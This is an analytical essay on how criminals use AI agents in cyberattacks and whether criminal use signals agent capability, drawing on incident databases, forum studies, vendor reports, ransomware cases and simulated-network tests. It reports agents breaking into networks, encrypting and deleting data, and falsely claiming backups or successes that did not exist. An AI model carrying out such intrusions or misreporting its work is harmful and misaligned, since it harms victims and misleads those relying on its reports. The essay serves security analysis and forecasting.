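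## How criminals use agents and what holds them back

Criminals don't bear the harm they do to others, so the threshold account predicts that some of them will let agents work alone sooner than companies do, especially in crimes where a failed attempt has few consequences for the offender. Until the end of 2025 there was little sign of this, and AI mostly helped people with crimes they were already committing. Reports of agents carrying out attacks multiplied in 2026, although a person often still chose the victim or stepped in during the attack.

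### Three ways to use AI in a crime

An offender can use AI as an aid, for instance to translate a scam message or fix a program, and still commit the crime themselves. An offender can also direct an agent, choosing the victim, supplying access or making some of the decisions while the agent does much of the work. In an unsupervised offence, no one chooses the individual victim or reviews what the agent does before the harm occurs.

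*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported cyberattacks, uses similar categories. It lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, ran semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The table combines the last two categories.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
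| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Growing interest in AI attacks of every kind could explain the rising totals but not the rising share in which AI acts alone. Security companies may be especially eager to publish such cases, which could explain the rising share, and only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. An attack can also count as run by AI alone even if a person picked the victim, so probably fewer than 25 of the recorded attacks were unsupervised. The database covers attackers with any motive and leaves out attacks that nobody wrote up, which must include most ordinary scams.

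### What offenders tell one another

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines what ordinary offenders do with AI. It uses CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels about cybercrime. A search for terms related to AI yielded 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

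A program grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them. They drew some at random, chose others from across the topics, and had a language model pick the rest for their relevance to AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random samples were essential because the threads the model picked wrongly made coding seem like the main use of AI. The model also put almost every thread in the wrong detailed category, so the researchers did not use those labels.

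Hughes and colleagues found that offenders benefited little. People who could already program saved some time on ordinary programming. Beginners gained little because they could already get ready-made attack programs cheaply or free, and they often knew too little to spot a model's mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of agents that run the business side of cybercrime.

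AI did help in schemes that were already highly automated and earned little per attempt. Offenders used it to run social media bots, fill spam websites that earn advertising money, and write to the targets of romance scams. They also used it to make automated activity look human. Some people sold fake nude images of real women, which Hughes and colleagues consider a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking.

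One forum user's reasoning in 2025 closely matched the compounding-errors argument. The user would use AI for basic code but "would not trust anything beyond my own supervision", because some part of so much code was bound to be wrong. (The researchers altered the wording of all quotations to protect people's identities.) This is one remark about a software project, not an attack, but it suggests that some people in these communities limit their use of AI because they expect errors to accumulate.

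The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026. By then, offenders had widely adopted AI for coding, but they still used it mainly for ordinary programming, and still only skilled users got good results. The agents that forum members discussed mostly did dull administrative work or ran bots. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, a problem that more reliable agents would not have solved.

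The study passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. The reviewers cannot have seen the July data, so the extension has had less scrutiny than the main results.

The forums are open to anyone, so the study reveals little about closed gangs. Successful users may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful criminal tools normally lead to a trade in guides and services, and they found hardly any such trade for agents. That argument is good for tools that offenders would want to sell, but weaker when a gang can earn more by using its agent than by selling it.

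### What security companies report

Security companies can see attacks and offenders that never appear on open forums, but they sell protection and benefit when people are alarmed. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) is more credible because its findings are fairly undramatic. It reports that criminals use AI to speed up routine work such as writing scam messages, forging documents and sorting stolen data, and that, contrary to expectations, they have not embraced fully autonomous hacking. It describes the market for "criminal AI" as unstable and full of hype. Many products are public models under a new name, and some are scams on other criminals.

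Cisco's security research group, Talos, had more direct evidence from prompts and other files that people left behind while using AI. It found that AI helped skilled attackers far more than it helped beginners, who could produce working malware but struggled to improve it.

One person used AI to help build a mass email system for lists of tens of millions of addresses. The system kept breaking, and the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The person repeatedly noticed implausible results, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, and told the AI to investigate. An agent working alone might have accepted the report and continued.

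Another operator used AI to write programs that searched for vulnerable websites and stole login details. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files held data from 54 of them (0.6%). AI was again an aid, since ordinary programs carried out the attacks. This avoids much of the problem of compounding errors, because the operator can correct a mistake in a program once, and the program then repeats the same actions thousands of times without a model making a new decision at each step.

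A Spanish-speaking attacker directed an agent to find weaknesses in apps that handle cryptocurrency. After guiding it through the early work, the attacker let it go through a list of targets on its own. In at least one case, the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw funds. The attacker gave the agent more freedom after seeing it work, much as experienced users of Claude Code do.

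The closest example of unsupervised use that Talos describes is Hephaestus, a toolkit that could carry out an entire intrusion without human action. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, over a period of months. Talos warns that criminals doing this kind of work are hard to distinguish from security testers working for a client, so Hephaestus is better evidence that unattended intrusions are possible than that criminals have adopted them.

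Trend Micro has made the boldest claims, but they are forecasts. According to ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'*, the company expects chains of agents to run entire criminal businesses and to make previously unprofitable attacks profitable. Even so, its head of forward-looking threat research, Robert McArdle, expects automation to come gradually. Similarly, Rapid7, Talos, and Hughes and colleagues all describe AI as speeding up familiar crimes today, while people still have to do or correct much of the work.

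### Campaigns up to February 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign. ITPro says the agent helped find targets, collect login details and break into the networks of 17 organisations in healthcare, emergency services and government. The agent worked under a person's direction. The 17 organisations are known victims, so the figure does not show how often the agent failed.

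Three months later, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had also directed agents, but for espionage rather than money. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI to coordinate widely available tools on a larger scale and invented no new techniques. They also cite a press article in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's claim that the attack was 90% autonomous. They say the article suggests that the agents failed often. The agents also produced false results that people had to check.

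Even if the 90% figure is right, the agents may not have been nearly ready to work alone. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the agent works alone, the attack succeeds 37% of the time. If a person takes over every tenth step and uses it to fix any mistake in the previous nine, the attack always succeeds, although the agent still does 90% of the work.

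Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender writes in The Hacker News that agents have falsely reported success in some AI attacks that never happened. An attacker who relies on such a report may plan the next stage around access they don't have.

In February 2026, Amazon described a campaign in which an apparently unskilled, Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The attacker used several commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest what to do next inside a victim's network, according to Amazon's account as quoted in Krebs on Security (2026). By that account, the attacker used AI very extensively, but as an aid. Amazon does not link the attacker to a government in the quoted account.

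When this attacker met strong defences, they moved on to an easier target. This is an easy way to cope with unreliable AI. Repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so trying again on the same well-defended network would probably have failed. A different network offers a new chance of success, and a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack has thousands to choose from. A company that uses agents to process its customers' invoices can't replace the difficult ones with easier ones.

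### Cases since June 2026

In late June, an agent carried out what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into one server, moved on to a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent worked out why and issued a correct fix 31 seconds later.

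The agent handled less visible mistakes badly. It did not save the encryption key, and Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The key did appear once in the program's output, however, so the attacker may have been able to copy it. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the databases it was about to delete, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The payment address in the ransom note works, but it is also a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation. Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled the address or the model had reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

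The failed login produced an error message, but nothing in the run drew attention to the unsaved key. An agent that recovers quickly from obvious failures can therefore complete every stage of an extortion attack and still leave the attacker without a key to sell.

A person was more involved than the phrase "end to end" implies. In *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark told CyberScoop that someone had chosen the victim and set up the operation and its servers. The database login apparently came from an earlier break-in. The agent therefore counts as directed by a person, although nobody seems to have reviewed its deletions beforehand. Sysdig believes the attacker wanted money and found no link to a state or a known gang. Expel, another security company, took a calmer view in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026),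 granting that such attacks sound scary but considering the bigger picture more important.

Reports became more frequent in the autumn. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies. Some of the break-ins cost about $50. Attackers also used a system of 44 agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). A person could hardly review every action at that scale, so the agents in both campaigns probably worked unsupervised for long stretches, even if people chose the targets.

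In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Confirmed attacks overstate the typical success rate, because victims are more likely to notice, investigate and report a break-in than a failed attempt. In Beinsure's account, which includes failures, about one attack in twelve succeeded.

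India's computer emergency agency also warned that month that attackers had used AI to help them abuse trusted business procedures and cause unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Hogg's *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (2026), in Canada's Digital Journal, describes a specialist who spent a weekend taking calls from companies under AI-enabled attack and found that the response firms he contacted had no capacity left.

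Journalists disagree about how much attackers supervise their agents. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study that found agents acting autonomously in criminal campaigns, while *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers as "AI agent babysitters". Both can be right, since a person may let several agents act without approval, watch them, and step in when one gets stuck.

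Nearly all of these cases came after Rapid7's June report and the forum data, which end in July, so they do not contradict either source. But because of these cases, the conclusion that criminals gain little from agents now looks out of date for hacking. For fraud, there is much less evidence from the second half of 2026.

### Fraud, extortion and espionage

A failed attempt hurts some criminals more than others. Mass fraud and indiscriminate attacks on websites can be profitable even if most attempts fail, so a success rate of one in twelve, or even 0.6%, may be enough. Zugec gives the example of an attack that costs $5 and yields a $500 ransom. If a failure costs nothing beyond the $5, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 100 succeeds. Small businesses that were once not worth a hacker's time can then become profitable targets.

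Competition raises the success rate attackers need. Forum members said their earnings were falling as more people automated the same schemes and potential victims grew more suspicious. If the average payoff in Zugec's example fell from $500 to $50, the attacker would need one success in ten. Fraud with agents can therefore become less profitable even as the agents become more reliable.

Criminals who use ransomware must also be able to restore the data, because victims pay to get it back. Zugec argues that an AI tool that destroyed the data or the decryption key even 5% of the time would ruin the business, since word would spread that paying doesn't work. This is probably too strong. A victim who would pay up to $1 million for certain recovery should still pay up to $950,000 for a 95% chance of it. A 5% failure rate would ruin the business only if a few well-known failures led victims, or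 the insurers and negotiators who advise them, to refuse to pay at all.

The damage would fall mostly on established gangs, which expect to collect ransoms for years and have reputations to protect. A newcomer that destroys one victim's data harms every gang's credibility but loses little itself. Careless newcomers would therefore probably be the first to use unreliable agents, and the June attack fits that pattern. Zugec acknowledges that some new groups already cheat their victims regardless of the effect on the market.

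Large gangs have a strong reason to want agents that work. According to Zugec, the hackers who carry out attacks for a ransomware group typically keep about 80% of the proceeds. If an agent replaced them at negligible cost, the group would earn as much from one successful attack as it now earns from five. Zugec does not expect this soon, but because of this incentive, established gangs may accept a much lower success rate from an agent than from a person, as long as its failures don't damage their reputation.

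State-backed spies usually want to remain unnoticed, so a failed attack can set them back by more than the effort they put into it. An agent that attacks a decoy by mistake can expose servers and tools that took months to prepare. Zugec compares mass attacks to 1,000 people banging on the front door of a house when a burglar would rather pick the lock at the back. Governments can also afford skilled staff to supervise agents. Both considerations favour keeping agents under close human direction, as the group in Anthropic's espionage case did.

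### Cheap labour, safeguards and the risk of arrest

An agent also competes with the ways criminals already get work done. Hughes and colleagues describe an industry in which offenders rent attack services, buy ready-made programs and hire poorly paid workers for the remaining tasks. For much of this work, the existing tools are cheap, familiar and more predictable than an agent. Even an agent that rarely made mistakes would save criminals only a little money where a $20 program already does the job.

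Other parts of the work still need people. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that hackers have launched so many AI-based attacks that they don't have time to collect ransoms. If breaking in took 80% of a gang's time and negotiating took the other 20%, an agent that did all the breaking in would let the gang complete at most five times as many extortions. To complete more than that, the gang would need more negotiators, or agents it trusted to negotiate.

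The evidence conflicts on how well AI companies' safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues found that they work better than critics assume. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Talos found that the safeguards gave little protection and that most of the people whose records it recovered got the help they wanted. The two sources cover different people, since forum complaints come disproportionately from beginners who failed, while long records of AI use come from people who had some reason to continue. Safeguards may therefore deter many casual offenders but do little against determined ones, who can also switch to a model without safeguards.

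Using AI can also make an offender easier to catch. Talos could reconstruct whole operations because the tools had kept records of the prompts, and Hughes and colleagues point out that police can monitor chatbots for criminal activity. Agents add to the risk of arrest by making many more attempts possible. If each attempt carries an independent one in 10,000 chance of leading to an arrest, a person who makes 100 attempts runs a risk of about 1%, while someone whose agent makes 10,000 attempts runs a risk of about 63%. Offenders beyond the reach of the police can ignore this, but for others the risk grows with every attempt, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

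## Whether criminal use gives early notice of what agents can do

A leading indicator is a sign that reliably changes before the thing people want to predict. For example, orders for bricks rise before the number of finished houses does. Crime could be a leading indicator of what AI agents can do if criminals let agents work alone as soon as the agents are good enough, while companies are still waiting for legal approval.

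Criminal use may give early notice of what agents can do because criminals don't need approval from a compliance department, and many of them lose little when an attempt fails, so they can try agents on real targets. They also have little reason to keep using agents that don't make money, whereas a company may adopt agents to impress investors. If many gangs kept using agents for years, that would be good evidence that the agents earned more than they cost.

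### The missing crime wave of 2025

In *Fermi Redux*, a May 2025 essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily, Malcolm Murray asked why AI-enabled cybercrime was so hard to see. AI models had been beating average people on coding tests for three years, and cybersecurity experts he surveyed in 2024 had forecast large increases in crime by the time he wrote. Losses reported to the FBI were rising, but without a sudden jump.

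Murray considered six explanations and thought three unlikely. He doubted that AI companies' safeguards were stopping criminals, because people kept finding ways around them and models with few controls were not far behind the best. He also doubted that criminals were slow adopters, since ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days and criminals spend much of their lives online. He thought the least likely explanation was that criminals were holding back to avoid provoking a crackdown, because that would take more cooperation than they are likely to manage.

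The argument about slow adoption is weak because, although signing up for a chatbot takes minutes, a gang that wants to rely on agents has to change how it works. Hughes and colleagues point out that adapting new software to local needs often takes a long time, and that criminal businesses have no outside investors to pay for failed experiments.

Murray found the other three explanations more plausible. First, real work is messier than a test, and a programmer friend had told him that cleaning up an AI model's errors took as long as doing the job by hand. Second, cybercrime was already efficient and lucrative, so changing it might not be worthwhile. Third, AI might be able to do only parts of an attack. Murray used the "cyber kill chain", which describes an attack as a series of stages that each depend on the ones before. Tests had shown that models were good at early stages, such as writing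 a deceptive email, but provided little evidence about later ones. Under the product rule, an agent that always fails at one stage never completes an attack, however well it does the others.

This last explanation is now the most outdated, because agents have since completed whole attacks in tests. Murray also left out the possibility that some criminal use of AI went unrecognised. The victim of a well-written scam usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and figures for total losses don't separate the two. If AI had caused a twentieth of the losses in a year when the total rose by a quarter, the total would have looked much the same as if AI had caused none.

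### Why criminals may follow instead of lead

Hughes and colleagues argue that new attack techniques come mostly from universities, security companies and governments, and rarely from the criminal underground, which lacks the money and skills for research. Criminals are better at turning mature technology into a business, and an old, cheap program works well enough for many of their jobs. If this is right, laboratories and lawful users should normally get new abilities before criminals do.

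Safeguards can also keep criminals from using an ability that agents already have. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even rare refusals matter in a long attack, because they compound as errors do. If a safeguard blocks 2% of steps and the offender can't get past it, an agent that never makes a mistake will complete only 13% of 100-step attacks. Someone who saw only the failed attacks could easily conclude that the agent lacked the ability to carry them out.

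Offenders can avoid these controls by using open-weight models, which are weaker but whose parameters anyone can download and run. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that one of them, GLM-5.2, had refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

Hilt and McArdle of Trend Micro say most criminals are still experimenting with simple uses of AI. They expect most to change their methods only after a leading group proves that a business run by agents makes money, and then to do so quickly. They compare this with the way cryptocurrency transformed ransomware. If they are right, a surge in criminal use would follow the first visible profit, which could come long after agents became capable. Hilt and McArdle had themselves built a working system while most criminals were still experimenting.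 It sorts millions of stolen records, picks out valuable victims and writes extortion emails to their executives, a job that used to take people weeks.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The most direct evidence of what agents can do alone comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that researchers build for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. Each step is a stage of the attack and may take an agent many actions.

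In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the three successes, and a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed a range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

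If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would imply a failure rate of about 3.7% per step, and the average attempt would have completed 18 steps. The actual average of 22 suggests attempts tended to fail later, perhaps at a few hard steps. GLM-5.2 likewise kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Ten attempts are too few to settle this, and the institute can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

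The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier range, no deliberately planted weakness. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The models also built or repaired tools as needed. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

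These runs show that compounding errors no longer prevent the best agents from finishing a long attack under test conditions, but they don't establish the reliability that much unsupervised work needs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all the runs were on one network. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

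Because the test has no security team, an agent can make mistakes without being caught. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes during an attack and repairs them all. It succeeds if nobody is watching, but if each mistake has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, its chance of success falls to 36%. A real company may also have poor defences and notice nothing, so the test probably predicts success against some companies much better than others.

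*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found rapid progress. On a set of multi-step attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% and GPT-6 Astra had 59%. On a separate test with real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

### How far behind open models are

Criminals who rely on open-weight models can't yet use agents as good as those built on the best closed models. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests,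 so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind on general benchmarks. If the gap in hacking stays at six to seven months, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra should appear around May or June 2027. It would then take time for criminals to learn to use it and for investigators to notice.

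Hughes and colleagues found that many offenders instead use ordinary commercial models. Those models are newer but have safeguards, so either choice can leave an offender with less ability than the laboratories measure.

### Four tests of the indicator

Criminal use gives early notice that agents can complete an attack without help only if four conditions hold. Criminals must use agents this way before other evidence shows that it's possible. They must do so only if agents are capable of it, or there will be false alarms. Other people must be able to see the use, and see it early enough to act. The table compares the main events.

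| Period | Controlled tests | Lawful use | Criminal and state-backed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | No model had completed The Last Ones | Most agents in a survey of builders ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in | People directed agents in an extortion campaign (reported in August) and an espionage campaign (reported in November) |
| January to March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, later averaged 16 of 32 steps | OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | An attacker used AI as an aid to break into more than 600 devices |
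| April to July 2026 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones | Anthropic gave security researchers limited access to Mythos Preview | An agent ran a ransomware attack after a person chose the victim |
| August to October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's attack scenarios | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | Suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous agents |
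| November and December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy | Researchers reported that AI found flaws in connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could | Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents |

The entry on suspected Chinese hackers comes from *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by Booz Allen, a consultancy that urges the United States to invest more in AI for attack and defence. The entry on connected devices comes from Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026).

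Criminal use mostly came after other evidence of what agents could do. The offender in the extortion campaign used Claude Code, which programmers were already using. An agent completed a whole simulated attack in April, and the first documented ransomware attack of this kind followed in late June. The espionage campaign is the best counterexample, because Anthropic reported it about five months before any model completed The Last Ones. It was an accurate sign that agents would soon attack networks without help, but people still directed the agents in that campaign, and the attackers were state-backed spies rather than ordinary criminals. The clearest real intrusion without a human attacker happened at Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke in during testing.

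False alarms are likely because criminals can profit from agents that usually fail. In the autumn campaign against more than 1,200 websites, about one attack in 12 succeeded. If each attack took 100 steps that all had to go right, the error rate would be about 2.5% per step. A company that needed 99% success over 100 steps would need an error rate of about 0.01% per step, more than 200 times lower. Criminals could therefore start using agents heavily while the agents were still far too unreliable for company work such as payroll.

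The same incentives that lead criminals to adopt agents early therefore make their behaviour less informative about what agents can do. Unsupervised use of agents by established ransomware gangs or cautious spies, who have more to lose from a failure, would be better evidence that agents are reliable.

AI companies can watch for misuse on their own services, and security companies can see attacks on their customers, but neither can see what an offender does with an open model on a private computer unless the attack leaves traces. Detected cases can therefore fall while criminal use rises. Suppose that offenders use agents 100 times a month, 90 of them on commercial services, and that the services detect half of those, or 45 cases. If total use then doubles to 200 but only 80 uses are on commercial services, and the services still detect half, they find only 40. Growing interest in AI attacks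 can also lead to more reports even if the attacks don't increase.

Reports of criminal use also tend to arrive later than test results. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results less than three weeks later. A criminal case becomes public only after someone has carried out the attack, the victim has noticed it, and an investigator has found signs of an agent and decided to report them. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every 3.6 months, a report that arrives six months late describes agents that could handle tasks less than a third as long as current ones can.

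In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, without waiting for a wave of criminal cases. Uren (2026), in Lawfare, interprets the warning as an admission that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people any more.

### How much to infer from silence

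A simple calculation shows why the presence and the absence of criminal cases deserve different weights. Suppose you think there is an even chance that agents can complete a certain kind of attack without help. If they can, there is a 40% chance that someone will confirm a criminal case within six months, and a 60% chance of silence. If they can't, there is still a 5% chance of an apparent confirmation, because investigators make mistakes, and a 95% chance of silence. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

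P(capable, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%

P(capable, given a confirmed case) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 89%

A confirmed case raises the probability that agents are capable by 39 percentage points, because such a case would be eight times as likely if they are capable than if they are not. The absence of a confirmed case lowers the probability by only 11 points, because that is the more likely outcome even if agents are capable.

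The table varies the assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of a confirmed case if agents are capable | Chance if they are not | Belief after silence | Belief after a confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 5% | 39% | 89% |
| Criminals hide their use better | 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| Investigators raise more false alarms | 40% | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Original chances, but belief starts at 95% | 40% | 5% | 92% | 99% |

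If criminals hide their use well, a lack of reported cases is almost no evidence about what agents can do. The last row applies when controlled tests have already settled most of the question, as the ranges did for attacks on undefended networks. A criminal case then adds little evidence about agents' ability, though we may still learn a good deal about criminals from it.

Repeated silence is also weaker evidence than it seems. If three silent periods were independent, they would lower the probability in the original example from 50% to 20%. But if nobody saw anything in the first period because offenders were using private computers, the same cause will probably hide them in the next two, so three silent periods could be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

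Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. In early October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. This was followed by "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but was nervous about it.

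Neither the quiet month nor the rush that followed measures criminal use, because criminals may need more than a month to build attacks around a new model, and defenders who search for flaws with AI also produce disclosures. Lambert notes that a flaw is only one part of an attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A criminal would still have to attract people to a malicious website, find something valuable on their computers and turn it into money.

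### What criminal use could indicate instead

Criminal use may be a better sign of what agents cost than of how reliable they are. A median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a successful attack paid $10,000 and a failed one cost nothing beyond the run, an offender would break even at a success rate of 4.3% with the older model and 1.7% with the newer one. Some crimes would become profitable even if the newer model were no more likely to succeed, so a rise in attacks on small businesses could reflect the lower cost.

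The number of failed attempts behind each success could show how much failure offenders will tolerate. If they keep going when one attempt in 12 succeeds but give up when only one in 200 does, researchers could estimate what they gain from a success relative to the cost of an attempt. Most case reports leave out the number of failures, but decoy networks could supply part of this count because they can record an attack whether or not it works.

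AI companies could publish figures for each kind of misuse, which would be more useful than individual cases. The figures would show how many attempts the company detected, how far the agent got, how often a person stepped in, and whether an error, a safeguard or a defence ended the attempt. Outsiders could then tell whether agents failed because they were incapable or because something blocked them.

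Controlled tests give better advance notice of what agents can do than criminal use does, especially if the institute adds active defenders and repeats each test on many networks. Running the same tests on open models would also show how long defenders have before anyone can use an ability without safeguards.
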